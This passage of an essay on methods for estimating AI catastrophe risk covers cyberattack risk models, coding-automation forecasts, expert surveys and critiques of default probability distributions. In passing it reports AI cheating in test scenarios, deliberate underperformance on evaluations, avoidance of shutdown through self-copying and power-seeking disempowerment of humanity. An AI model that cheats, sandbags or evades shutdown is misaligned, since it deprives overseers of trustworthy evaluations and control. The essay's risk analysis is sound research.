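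If each of the four layers has a 50 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, the probability of catastrophe is 1/16, or about 6 per cent. We could instead count five possible outcomes, since either one of the four layers saves humanity or none does. Treating those five as equally likely gives 20 per cent. Assuming that all four layers have the same unknown chance of failing, with a uniform distribution from 0 to 1, also gives 20 per cent. The principle of insufficient reason gives different answers depending on how we describe what we don't know, as it does with the annual probability of a disaster and its logarithm.

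### Cyberattacks: incident data, benchmarks and nine experts

The non-profit SaferAI has built much more detailed models, though of a smaller danger. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing to espionage by states. For each, the expected yearly loss is

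attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into a network and moving through it.

The team first estimated these quantities for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. They used incident reports, case studies and data from security companies and government agencies, and an expert reviewed each model. They tested whether such a review would catch mistakes by giving one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning behind them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is one of the few direct tests of inputs in this literature, although it involved only one reviewer.

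The team then needed to estimate how much AI would change each quantity. Nobody has measured this in real attacks, so they used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks for AI. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The team asked experts to imagine an AI that could reliably solve every task up to a certain difficulty, and to estimate, for instance, how likely a criminal group with that AI would be to complete one step of an attack.

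Of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached, nine took part. They worked on only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. It had ten quantities to estimate at each of five levels of AI ability, so each expert had up to 50 estimates to make and could revise them after a discussion. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a range and a level of confidence in that range, the format that made intervals more realistic in earlier studies.

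The team fitted a beta distribution to each probability and a PERT distribution to each quantity with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers. They chose the beta because it is flexible and cannot produce values below 0 or above 1. A beta distribution has only two parameters, so it generally cannot match a best guess and two percentiles exactly. A bad fit would be a warning that the shape is wrong.

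Unlike the PERT distribution for skin absorption, the ones here have end points that a computer search found to fit the experts' ranges. The experts did not state an absolute minimum and maximum, so each quantity has a hard upper limit that no expert chose. This could matter for damage per attack, because a few huge losses may account for much of the total.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their distributions describe uncertainty about the average attack, not the variation from one attack to the next. They say this approach probably underestimates the total risk if losses have a long tail, and they recommend modelling the tail separately. In EPA's terms, the 95th percentile of their results is a cautious estimate of the expected loss, not an estimate of the loss in an unusually bad year.

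To combine the experts' distributions, the computer picks one expert at random for each round and uses that person's distributions for every quantity. This keeps a pessimist's answers together and avoids the problem of mixing survey answers premise by premise.

For the other eight scenarios, the team replaced the human experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70 per cent. Because the quantities are multiplied together, halving three of them reduces the expected loss to one-eighth. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was much higher than the model's, in places by more than a factor of ten.

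Some of the human answers were odd too. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of their estimate without it, although AI was supposed to help the attackers. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance from the average and width of the range was 0.38 on average, and ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.80 for another.

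In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the best AI of autumn 2025 than without AI. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their checks mostly compare one set of judgements with another, and they point out that two methods can agree and both be wrong. For a real test, they want to publish predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps attackers. Security companies could also check the ransomware model's prediction that attacks per criminal group will rise noticeably once AI can solve all of BountyBench.

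The method is meant to extend to biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI. For biological weapons, the scarcity of recent attacks at least puts an upper limit on the risk without AI, much as a record of safe runs does. The team notes that loss of control has no baseline in the same sense, because the danger does not exist without AI. The step that used the most real data would therefore have no data to draw on.

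### Bands in place of distributions

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, avoid choosing a distribution. Their assessors put each risk in a broad band of likelihood and a band of severity, and write down their assumptions. As Murray and colleagues summarise it, the likelihood comes from

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

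When the evidence is thin, a band reflects it better than a precise figure, but the range widens quickly when bands are multiplied. Suppose an assessor puts the first of the three probabilities between 0.1 and 1, and the other two between 0.01 and 0.1. By interval arithmetic, the product is anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, a factor of 1,000, although each input spans only a factor of ten. The assessor still has to justify the ends of each band, and in most cases judgement is the only source.

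### Forecasts of when AI will automate coding

Carlsmith's first premise depends on how fast AI improves, which researchers can at least partly measure. METR tests AI systems on tasks, mostly in software, that it has also timed skilled people doing. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025, that public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

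The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's time horizons as an input to its original model of when AI will automate programming. Its milestone, the Automated Coder, is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. To forecast that date from time horizons, the group needs two more inputs: how long a horizon an Automated Coder requires, and whether the doubling time will stay the same.

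Neither is a measurement. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it will reach a working month (167 hours) in about 9 months and a working year (2,000 hours) in about 22. Choosing the working year as the threshold instead of the working month moves the date back by more than a year.

The assumption about future doublings can matter even more. In the group's earlier model for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in 2025, many inputs were lognormal distributions fitted to the forecasters' own 80 per cent ranges. One version of the model also assumed that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, then all the doublings together, including the first, take

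T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 10T months, or three years if T is 3.6. If each doubling is only 5 per cent faster than the last, this takes six years. The blogger titotal objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that the forecasters had little evidence for such a curve. A few years of data fit a constant doubling time and a slowly shrinking one almost equally well, so they are little help in choosing the assumption that most affects the long-range result.

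The AI Futures Project has since changed both its dates and its methods. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An update in August 2026 added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up work. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence was an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. This estimate is closer to the quantity of interest than a score on software tasks, but it comes from a single company and still needs extrapolating.

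### Measured, surrogate and unmeasured inputs

Some inputs to AI catastrophe models are measurements of the quantity itself, some are measurements of something related, and the rest are not based on measurements.

| Input | Where the number comes from | Form in the model | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of software task that AI can complete | METR's tests | Trend | Measured |
| Success and damage of cyberattacks without AI | Incident data, case studies, expert review | Beta or PERT | Partly measured |
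| Effect of AI on those attacks | Benchmark scores, translated by experts | Beta or PERT | Surrogate |
| Horizon that an Automated Coder needs | Forecasters' judgement | Varies | Unmeasured |
| Chance that power-seeking AI permanently disempowers humanity | Carlsmith's judgement | Single number, 40% | Unmeasured |

The measured inputs are useful, but they are mostly about what AI can do, which settles only a small part of the argument. Treating Carlsmith's first premise as certain would raise the overall probability from 5.1 to 7.9 per cent. Changing the fifth premise from 40 per cent to 4 per cent would lower it to 0.5 per cent, and changing that premise to 100 per cent would raise it to 12.8 per cent.

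Benchmarks are surrogate data, like a fish survey from a different lake than the one being studied. Murray and colleagues considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected all but two, often because they consisted of multiple-choice questions or used another AI to mark the answers. Neither of the remaining benchmarks measures social engineering, or tricking people into giving access. The team still used them for scenarios that depend on social engineering, assuming that an AI that is better at hacking puzzles is also better at deception, and they list this assumption as a limitation.

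Rates of misbehaviour in tests are another surrogate. None of the models above uses such a rate directly, but an analyst might want one for Carlsmith's fourth premise. The security company Gray Swan published cheating rates across 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). The rates ranged from 0.8 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

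To use the lower figure, the analyst has to know how often real work resembles the test. Suppose a company gives an AI a million tasks a month. If every task offers the same opportunity to cheat as the test scenarios, a rate of 0.8 per cent means 8,000 cases a month. If only one task in a thousand does, it means eight. The test measures the rate precisely but doesn't measure how many real tasks offer that opportunity. The analyst would also have to connect cheating on a task with seeking power, which is a much larger extrapolation than from one lake to another.

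Some of these surrogates may consistently underestimate what a system can do. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that benchmarks, evaluations and red teaming (in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour) can establish only a lower bound on a system's capabilities. Testers may not have found the right way to ask, and systems may detect a test and behave differently. Murray and colleagues add that if AI systems deliberately do badly on tests, every model that relies on the scores will underestimate the risk. Running several such models would not correct this error.

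The chance that a failure becomes irreversible has no obvious surrogate. Cases in which an AI causes damage and is then shut down are failures that people could correct. They might show how quickly people notice and respond, but the next system may be more capable than the ones in the record. Carlsmith reached 40 per cent by weighing how far $1 trillion of damage is from a total loss of human power against how badly things must already have gone for that damage to occur. Another person could accept that reasoning and still choose 10 or 80 per cent.

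### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

Surveying many people is one way to avoid relying on a single person. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, about 15 per cent of those invited. Different groups of respondents received one of three wordings of a question about the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

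*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports the results of the main tournament on the subject, held in 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who had very good records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts on various risks. They discussed the questions in teams and tried to persuade one another.

| Who answered | Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16% |
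| AI researchers | Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19% |
| AI researchers | Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | not given here |
| AI experts in the tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | not given here |

The researchers' means are two to three times their medians because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance. For the first question, an assessor who multiplied the size of the loss by the mean probability would get an expected loss about three times as high as one who used the median.

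The wording of the question also affected the answers. The group asked about a catastrophe caused by human inability to control AI gave a median probability twice as high as the group asked about a catastrophe caused by AI advances in general, even though the first is one case of the second and so cannot be more probable. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the difference suggests that many respondents did not have a settled probability to report.

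These numbers from the tournament are lower partly because they cover only extinction, and humanity could lose all power without dying out. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the tournament's median probabilities by 2100 were 2.1 per cent among superforecasters and 12 per cent among AI experts. The two groups differed widely on both questions.

In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, checked forecasts on some of its other questions whose answers are now known. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. On four questions about AI performance, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. One of the four was whether AI would win a gold medal at the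 International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to which superforecasters gave 2.3 per cent and experts 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

This is some reason to give the experts more weight on how fast AI will improve, though four questions about one technology are a small test, and one surprise can make several forecasts wrong at once. It is a weaker reason to prefer their 3 per cent estimate for extinction, because someone who forecasts mathematics results correctly can still misjudge whether people could regain control of a dangerous system.

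Individual forecasters have records too. In 2021, Kokotajlo published a year-by-year account of AI's future, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as a garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. This assessment comes from someone who helped write *AI 2027*, and it is an overall impression, not a score. Still, Kokotajlo's account shows that specific forecasts of AI progress can hold up reasonably well. The forecasts that people could check were again mostly about what AI would be able to do and how people would use it.

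The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 forecasters and experts to find out why people disagree so much about AI risk. The median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent in the concerned group and 0.12 per cent in the sceptical group, a more than 150-fold difference. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two groups by only about 5 per cent.

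## Whether these methods can justify inputs to AI catastrophe models

Forecasters disagree so widely about AI catastrophe that a critic can question the inputs to the models themselves. The argument runs as follows:

1. Analysts can justify an input with data, with knowledge of the process that produces it, or with judgement that has done well in tests.
2. The inputs that decide the results of AI catastrophe models have none of this support.
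3. Giving such an input a default distribution, such as a uniform, adds no evidence.
4. The results depend heavily on the defaults.
5. Therefore the results do not measure the risk.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: past observations, deduction from a reliable theory, and the forecaster's own judgement. They think all three fail for AI. They object to using such probabilities in public policy, but not to forecasting as research.

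### What counts as a justification

EPA is less strict than the critic about what can justify an input. The glossary of its *Guiding Principles* notes that assessors rarely have complete and representative exposure data, and that without such data their inferences are "inherently subjective". EPA also accepts distributions based on untested expert judgement.

Many risk scientists also accept subjective probabilities, because observed frequencies cannot express a lack of knowledge. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends comparing them with familiar events. For example, an assessor who gives a range of 25 to 50 per cent thinks the event is at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin tosses, and at most as likely as getting heads in a single toss. The assessor should also describe the knowledge behind the range and how strong it is.

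The critic's standard is reasonable if an input has to give other people a reason to accept the number, but too strict if it only has to describe somebody's opinion honestly. Narayanan and Kapoor have the first case in mind, because a government that restricts open AI models, for example, has to explain its decision to the companies and users it hurts. A private foundation can act on its staff's opinions when deciding how to spend its own money.

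### Data, mechanisms and track records

Evidence can support a probability estimate for an event that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to larger impacts that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture.

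In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that doing the same with deaths caused by AI would not work. There are too few deaths to establish a trend, and any trend would describe current AI rather than the future systems that people worry about.

Engineers have also estimated the probability of rare accidents by breaking them into parts. Jackson and colleagues describe the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which divided a reactor accident into smaller failures that people could observe, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. Carlsmith's six premises have a similar structure, but nobody has observed how often people fail to regain control of a power-seeking AI. The reactor method also requires analysts to list most of the ways a system might fail, which is much harder for a general-purpose AI. The deeper problem, which *Dark Speculation*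 (2025) calls "radical uncertainty", is that nobody has thought of some of the relevant events, so a list of premises cannot include them.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records cannot help either, because scoring rules barely penalize forecasters who overestimate tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never gives a probability below 1 per cent. If the two answer different sets of questions, it takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule.

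The test needs fewer questions if both forecasters answer the same ones, because then neither can benefit from which questions they happen to get. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's other assumptions, about 100,000 questions are then enough, or about 1,100 if every event has a true probability below 1 per cent. We can also check a single forecaster. If someone gives 1 per cent to each of 300 independent events and none happens, the forecasts were probably too high.

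Enough suitable questions can therefore reveal exaggeration of small risks. The harder problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor also raise, is that skill on those questions may not carry over to AI catastrophe. The critic is right about the most important inputs, such as the chance that people permanently lose control. But data support the inputs about what AI can already do, and Carlsmith gives reasons for his judgements, though nobody has tested them.

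### A probability for a single event

Ferson and colleagues say that using a default distribution has more in common with "wishful thinking" than with scientific deduction. For an event that can happen only once, even a uniform distribution makes a definite claim. This weakens the defense that a uniform distribution is meant only to avoid claiming too much, not to add evidence.

Suppose we don't know the probability p of a catastrophe and describe our uncertainty with a density f(p). To find the overall probability, we multiply each possible value of p by its weight and add the results:

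P(catastrophe) = ∫ p f(p) dp = mean of p

So the overall probability is the mean of the distribution, and its shape has no other effect. Three coins show why. One is certainly fair, one has an unknown bias with a uniform distribution from 0 to 1, and one is equally likely to have two heads or two tails:

| Coin | Heads on one toss | Heads on two tosses | Heads on the second toss, after a head on the first |
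|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly fair | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Unknown bias, uniform | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Two heads or two tails | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Anyone betting on one toss should treat all three coins alike. The shape of the distribution matters for repeated tosses, and for how much we learn from the first toss. Human extinction cannot happen twice, so a model's headline probability of extinction is like the single-toss probability in the first column. The shape still matters when deciding whether to do more research, because evidence changes a vague opinion more than a firm one.

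A default distribution therefore matters to the headline through its mean. For the disaster with an annual probability between one in a million and one in 100, the choice between a uniform and a log-uniform was in effect a choice between 0.5 and 0.11 per cent. A small chance of a high value can also dominate the mean. If an analyst is 90 per cent sure that the risk is one in 1,000 but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is 20 per cent, the mean is

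0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.021

About 96 per cent of the 2 per cent headline estimate comes from the less likely view. To defend that estimate, the analyst would have to defend the 10 per cent weight given to the less likely view, and evidence about the more likely view would hardly help.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Charles Jones, 2025) uses a distribution of this kind. In Jones's model, society chooses how much to spend now to reduce a single risk of extinction over roughly the next decade. Without any spending, the risk is uniformly distributed from 0 to 2 per cent, with a baseline of 1 per cent. At the baseline values, optimal spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year.

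If the other inputs stay at their baselines and society has to choose before learning the true risk, only the mean of that uniform distribution affects the choice. Suppose instead that the risk is either 0 or 2 per cent, with equal chances. Jones's equation gives spending of 0 in the first case and about 23 per cent of GDP in the second, an average of 11.6 per cent. But a society that cannot tell which case it is in should still spend 15.8 per cent, because the mean risk is still 1 per cent. Jones's headline figure of more than 8 per cent of GDP is the average of the best choices across many simulations, each of which assumes the inputs are known. It is useful for seeing how the answer varies, but it is not the best choice for a society that does not know the inputs.

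### Dividing the argument into steps

Suppose an analyst splits the argument for catastrophe into several premises, knows nothing about any of them and gives the probability of each a uniform distribution from 0 to 1. Each has a mean of 1/2. If the distributions are independent, the mean of the product is 1/2 multiplied by itself once for each premise:

| Number of premises | Mean risk | Median risk | Chance that the risk is above 10% |
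|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | 12.5% (1/8) | 6.9% | 40% |
| 6 | 1.6% (1/64) | 0.3% | 3% |

The analyst has no more evidence in one row than in another. Carlsmith stated his argument with six premises and with three, so the difference between the last two rows could arise in practice. He tried to keep his two sets of numbers consistent, but a default distribution is the same however many premises there are.

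The result also depends on whether the analyst breaks catastrophe or safety into separate conditions. If humanity is safe only when six conditions all hold, and the probability of each has a uniform distribution, the probability of safety is 1/64 and the risk is 98.4 per cent. An analyst could therefore get nearly any answer by adding conditions for catastrophe, which lowers the risk, or conditions for safety, which raises it.

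Restricting each premise to between 0.1 and 0.9 does not help much. The uniform distribution over that range still has a mean of 1/2, so six premises still give 1.6 per cent. If we use only the bounds, the product lies between

0.1⁶ = 0.000001 and 0.9⁶ = 0.53

That range, from one in a million to more than a half, better describes how little the analyst knows. But 0.1 and 0.9 are judgements too, and someone nearly certain of a premise would reject them.

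Each of Carlsmith's premises is conditional on the earlier ones, so multiplying fixed probabilities for them is exact. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers three things that people might preserve after a catastrophe: human life, civilisation and control over the future. If an analyst estimates a probability for each separately, given the same catastrophe, multiplying the three is valid only if the outcomes are independent and the definitions are consistent. Linked uncertainty also raises the estimated risk, as with the four layers of protection. If all six of Carlsmith's premises shared one unknown probability, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the mean of their product would be 1/7, or 14 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for six independent uniform distributions.

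These examples show that results can depend on defaults, but not that this is true of every AI model. Carlsmith used his own judgements, and Murray and colleagues asked experts about ransomware. The objection is strongest against an analyst who enters a uniform distribution because nothing else is available and then reports the mean as a finding.

### Decisions that cannot wait

Defenders of the models can reply that governments have to decide now, with whatever information they have. Jones compares AI with Covid-19, which led the United States to give up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. US agencies value a life at around $10 million in setting safety rules, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on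 reducing AI risk is worthwhile, even without counting future generations.

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praises Jones's approach and urges economists not to abandon important problems for lack of data. Shulman and Thornley also argue, in a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism*, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

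Urgency is a good reason to analyse the decision with rough inputs, but it does not make the inputs more accurate or help us choose between 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Some economists who build such models accept this. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes its probabilities as rough guesses, loosely linked to what experts have said, and makes no predictions from them.

### The number behind a refusal

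A related reply is that someone who refuses to state a probability still relies on one. Suppose a government turns down a $10 billion measure that would remove a tenth of the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe. If it compares costs with expected benefits, it is right to do so only if the probability is below

$10 billion ÷ (0.1 × $100 trillion) = 0.001

So the refusal implies that the government puts the risk below 0.1 per cent, if it accepts the figures for the loss and for how well the measure works. The government might instead follow a rule such as minimax regret, which needs no probability. But the reply shows that doing nothing also needs justification.

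Narayanan and Kapoor want more justification from people who propose restrictions than from people who oppose them, because restrictions limit freedom. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they reject restricting AI development, which they say is likely to increase the risk. A reader's comment under the essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would make it worse. The reader adds that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

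The comment is right. A preference for freedom is a legitimate reason to put the burden of proof on those who propose restrictions, but it is a value judgement and provides no evidence that the risk is low.

### Coherence and expert knowledge

In the Bayesian view, a probability is a degree of belief and does not have to be based on a frequency. A person's probabilities only have to be coherent, meaning they obey the rules of probability. Someone whose probabilities break these rules can be led to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money overall.

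Coherence rules out much less than a decision maker needs, since a person can coherently believe that the risk is one in a million or 90 per cent. But coherence does rule out the careless use of defaults. Suppose an analyst gives a premise a uniform distribution, so its probability is 1/2, and then splits the premise into two steps with independent uniform distributions, so its probability becomes 1/4. If the analyst accepts bets at both values, someone could buy a bet that pays $1 if the premise is true for 25 cents under one description and sell it back to the analyst for 50 cents under the other. To be coherent, the analyst has to choose one description, but an analyst who is ignorant about the premise has no reason to prefer either.

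Expert judgement can do more than a simple default distribution, because experts may know things that are not in any data set. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to the AI progress that later happened. They may also have noticed faults in an argument, or ways for developers to prevent an accident, that a default does not reflect. So an expert's 3 per cent contains more information than a mean of 1.6 per cent from six uniform distributions.

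Even if experts know something about the probability of an AI catastrophe, it is difficult to tell how much, because there is no record of similar outcomes to show how far their estimates could be from the truth. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating this probability, so each estimate depends on how the person making it weighs the arguments.

### Belief and plausibility

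An alternative is to report the evidence for and against a catastrophe separately. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) argues that probability represents randomness better than ignorance, and that most uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes from ignorance. It also argues that probability distributions impose structure that analysts can rarely justify.

Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die when we have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. We are certain of one star, so the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6.

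Lohn gets a single probability of 1/3 by assuming that the unseen sides are like the seen ones. If we instead gave each unseen side an even chance of having a star, the answer would be 5/12. Turning Belief and Plausibility into one probability therefore requires a default assumption, which matters more as ignorance grows. In one of Lohn's examples, an expert assigns 0.001 to evidence for catastrophe, 0.003 to evidence against it and 0.996 to ignorance. Lohn's formula, which leaves out the ignorance, gives a probability of 25 per cent. Splitting the ignorance evenly gives almost 50 per cent.

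The same problem arises when an analyst combines experts. Suppose two independent experts assign Beliefs of 15 and 20 per cent to a catastrophe. If they leave the rest unassigned to represent ignorance, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32 per cent. If they instead assign the remaining 85 and 80 per cent to no catastrophe, it is 3 or 4 per cent, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce strange results, and that asking experts for Belief still requires them to quantify the unknowable.

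The method is more useful for interviews than for calculation. Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. They could then distinguish someone who says 25 per cent because of a detailed argument from someone who says it because they have little idea.

### EPA's draft advice on rare events

EPA's pesticide office considered leaving rare events out of a model. Its draft *Guidance for Submission of Probabilistic Exposure Assessments* (1998) was for companies that wanted to submit Monte Carlo analyses of people's exposure to pesticides. An attachment describes a rare event as one with a low probability and a potentially large effect on the results. Its examples are widespread illegal use of a pesticide and gross errors in setting up the equipment that applies it.

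EPA reasons that the probabilities of such events are very hard to estimate and that no model can cover every scenario. Adding a rare event of unknown probability to the general model would therefore make the model less clear without improving understanding of reality.

The draft is dated 6 February 1998 and marked as not for citation or quotation, so it is evidence of what EPA staff thought, not of the agency's position. EPA's *March 1998 SAP Meeting Summary* (1998), from its scientific advisory panel, describes the document as interim guidance. PMRA, Canada's pesticide regulator, still gives the guidance as a draft, issued on 5 November 1998, in a list that includes EPA documents from as late as March 2000. The guidance is not on EPA's current list, *Guidance for Human Health Risk Assessments for Pesticides*, last updated in October 2024. It is unclear whether EPA ever issued a final version.

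The advice makes sense for the draft's examples, because EPA assumes they are rare enough to be relatively insignificant. But leaving out an event with a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10,000 loss would omit $100 of a $110 expected loss if the rest of the model gave an expected loss of $10.

Participants in the New York workshop recommended leaving inputs with no reasonable distribution out of a model and analysing them separately. A model of AI catastrophe cannot leave out the catastrophe, since that is its subject. The advice is more relevant to a general model, such as a forecast of how AI will affect GDP. Giving extinction an invented probability there would mix a speculative number with better-supported ones. It would be clearer to state that the forecast excludes extinction and analyse extinction separately.

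### Three uses for the inputs

Whether an input is good enough depends on its purpose. An analyst might want to find out which inputs matter, test whether a decision holds across plausible inputs, or supply a headline probability for cost-benefit analysis. The methods do not do equally well at all three:

| Method | Finding which inputs matter | Testing a decision | Headline probability of AI catastrophe |
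|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted and empirical distributions | Good for measured inputs | Good for measured inputs | No data for the decisive steps |
| Surrogate data, such as AI test results | Useful | Useful if the analyst varies the link to real use | Only with evidence for that link |
| Maximum entropy | Limited, because the scale affects the answer | One case among several | Not justified |
| Uniform and triangular distributions | Useful if the ranges reflect real knowledge | Useful as trial cases | Not justified |
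| Truncation | Useful for comparing results with and without a tail | Useful with several cut-offs | Not justified without a known limit |
| Expert-derived parameters | Good | Good if the analyst runs each expert separately | Only as a stated opinion |
| Bounds and scenarios | Good | Best | They do not give a single number |

To find out which inputs matter, an analyst needs ranges that differ for good reasons. If all six premises have the same uniform distribution, the simulation will rank them as equally important, because the analyst treated them identically. Bounds are more informative than identical distributions, and they are simple to use when the model multiplies the premises' probabilities. A premise that experts put between 80 and 100 per cent can change the result by a factor of at most 1.25, while one they put between 4 and 100 per cent can change it by a factor of up to 25. The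 second premise deserves more research, whatever the shape of its distribution.

### Whether a decision holds

Testing a decision often requires much less information than estimating the risk. In Jones's model, with the other inputs at their baselines, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is best if the risk of extinction over the next decade is above about 0.26 per cent, and spending nothing is best if it is below about 0.24 per cent. A government therefore does not need to know whether the risk is 1 or 10 per cent to decide whether to spend at least 1 per cent of GDP.

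The tournament's estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. If we spread the medians evenly over the decades to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent becomes about 0.05 per cent a decade, and the AI experts' 3 per cent becomes about 0.4 per cent. Jones's equation then gives no spending for the superforecasters' estimate and about 5 per cent of GDP for the experts'. Spreading the risk evenly is crude, and it would understate this decade's risk if the most dangerous period is close.

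Bounds on the premises can show what would settle the disagreement. Suppose an analyst divides the decade's risk into six premises. If each premise's probability is bounded only between 0.1 and 0.9, the product could be above or below the 0.26 per cent needed to justify the spending. But if the analyst can show that each premise is at least 38 per cent likely when the earlier ones are true, the product is at least 0.30 per cent and the spending is worthwhile. People could then argue about whether any premise falls below 38 per cent without agreeing on exact probabilities.

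The effectiveness of safety spending is also a doubtful input. Jones assumes that unlimited spending could eliminate half of the risk, and gives this share a uniform distribution from 0 to 1. If the true share were a tenth, the optimal spending would be zero even if the risk were 1 per cent. The decision therefore depends at least as much on whether safety research works as on how likely extinction is, and whether the research works may be easier to study.

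The threshold also depends on the policy. A ban on AI development would give up benefits that safety research would not, so it is worthwhile only at a higher risk. Showing that some safety spending is justified under every plausible input therefore does not show that a ban is justified.

### A headline for cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis needs a mean, and an analyst can get one from a default distribution without any evidence. Truncating the distribution, which can also be done without evidence, then changes the mean. When six premises are each given a uniform distribution, only 3 per cent of the simulated risks are above 10 per cent, but they contribute almost a third of the mean. Discarding them as unrealistic would lower the mean from 1.6 to 1.1 per cent.

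Of these methods, only expert judgement can produce a headline probability that contains any information about the decisive steps. The analyst should present it as the opinion of named people or groups, with their reasons and the range of their answers. Expressing it as a distribution does not make it better supported. For a single extinction event, a uniform distribution from 0 to 2 per cent gives the same headline probability as writing 1 per cent, and the single number is easier to recognise as a judgement.

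Even a reliable headline probability of catastrophe would be incomplete. Another reader, commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, points out that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, and that the risk without any safety work is unclear because companies make their systems more controllable in order to sell them. *The Economics of p(doom)* adds that scenarios with the same probability of catastrophe can lead to very different economic growth and welfare.

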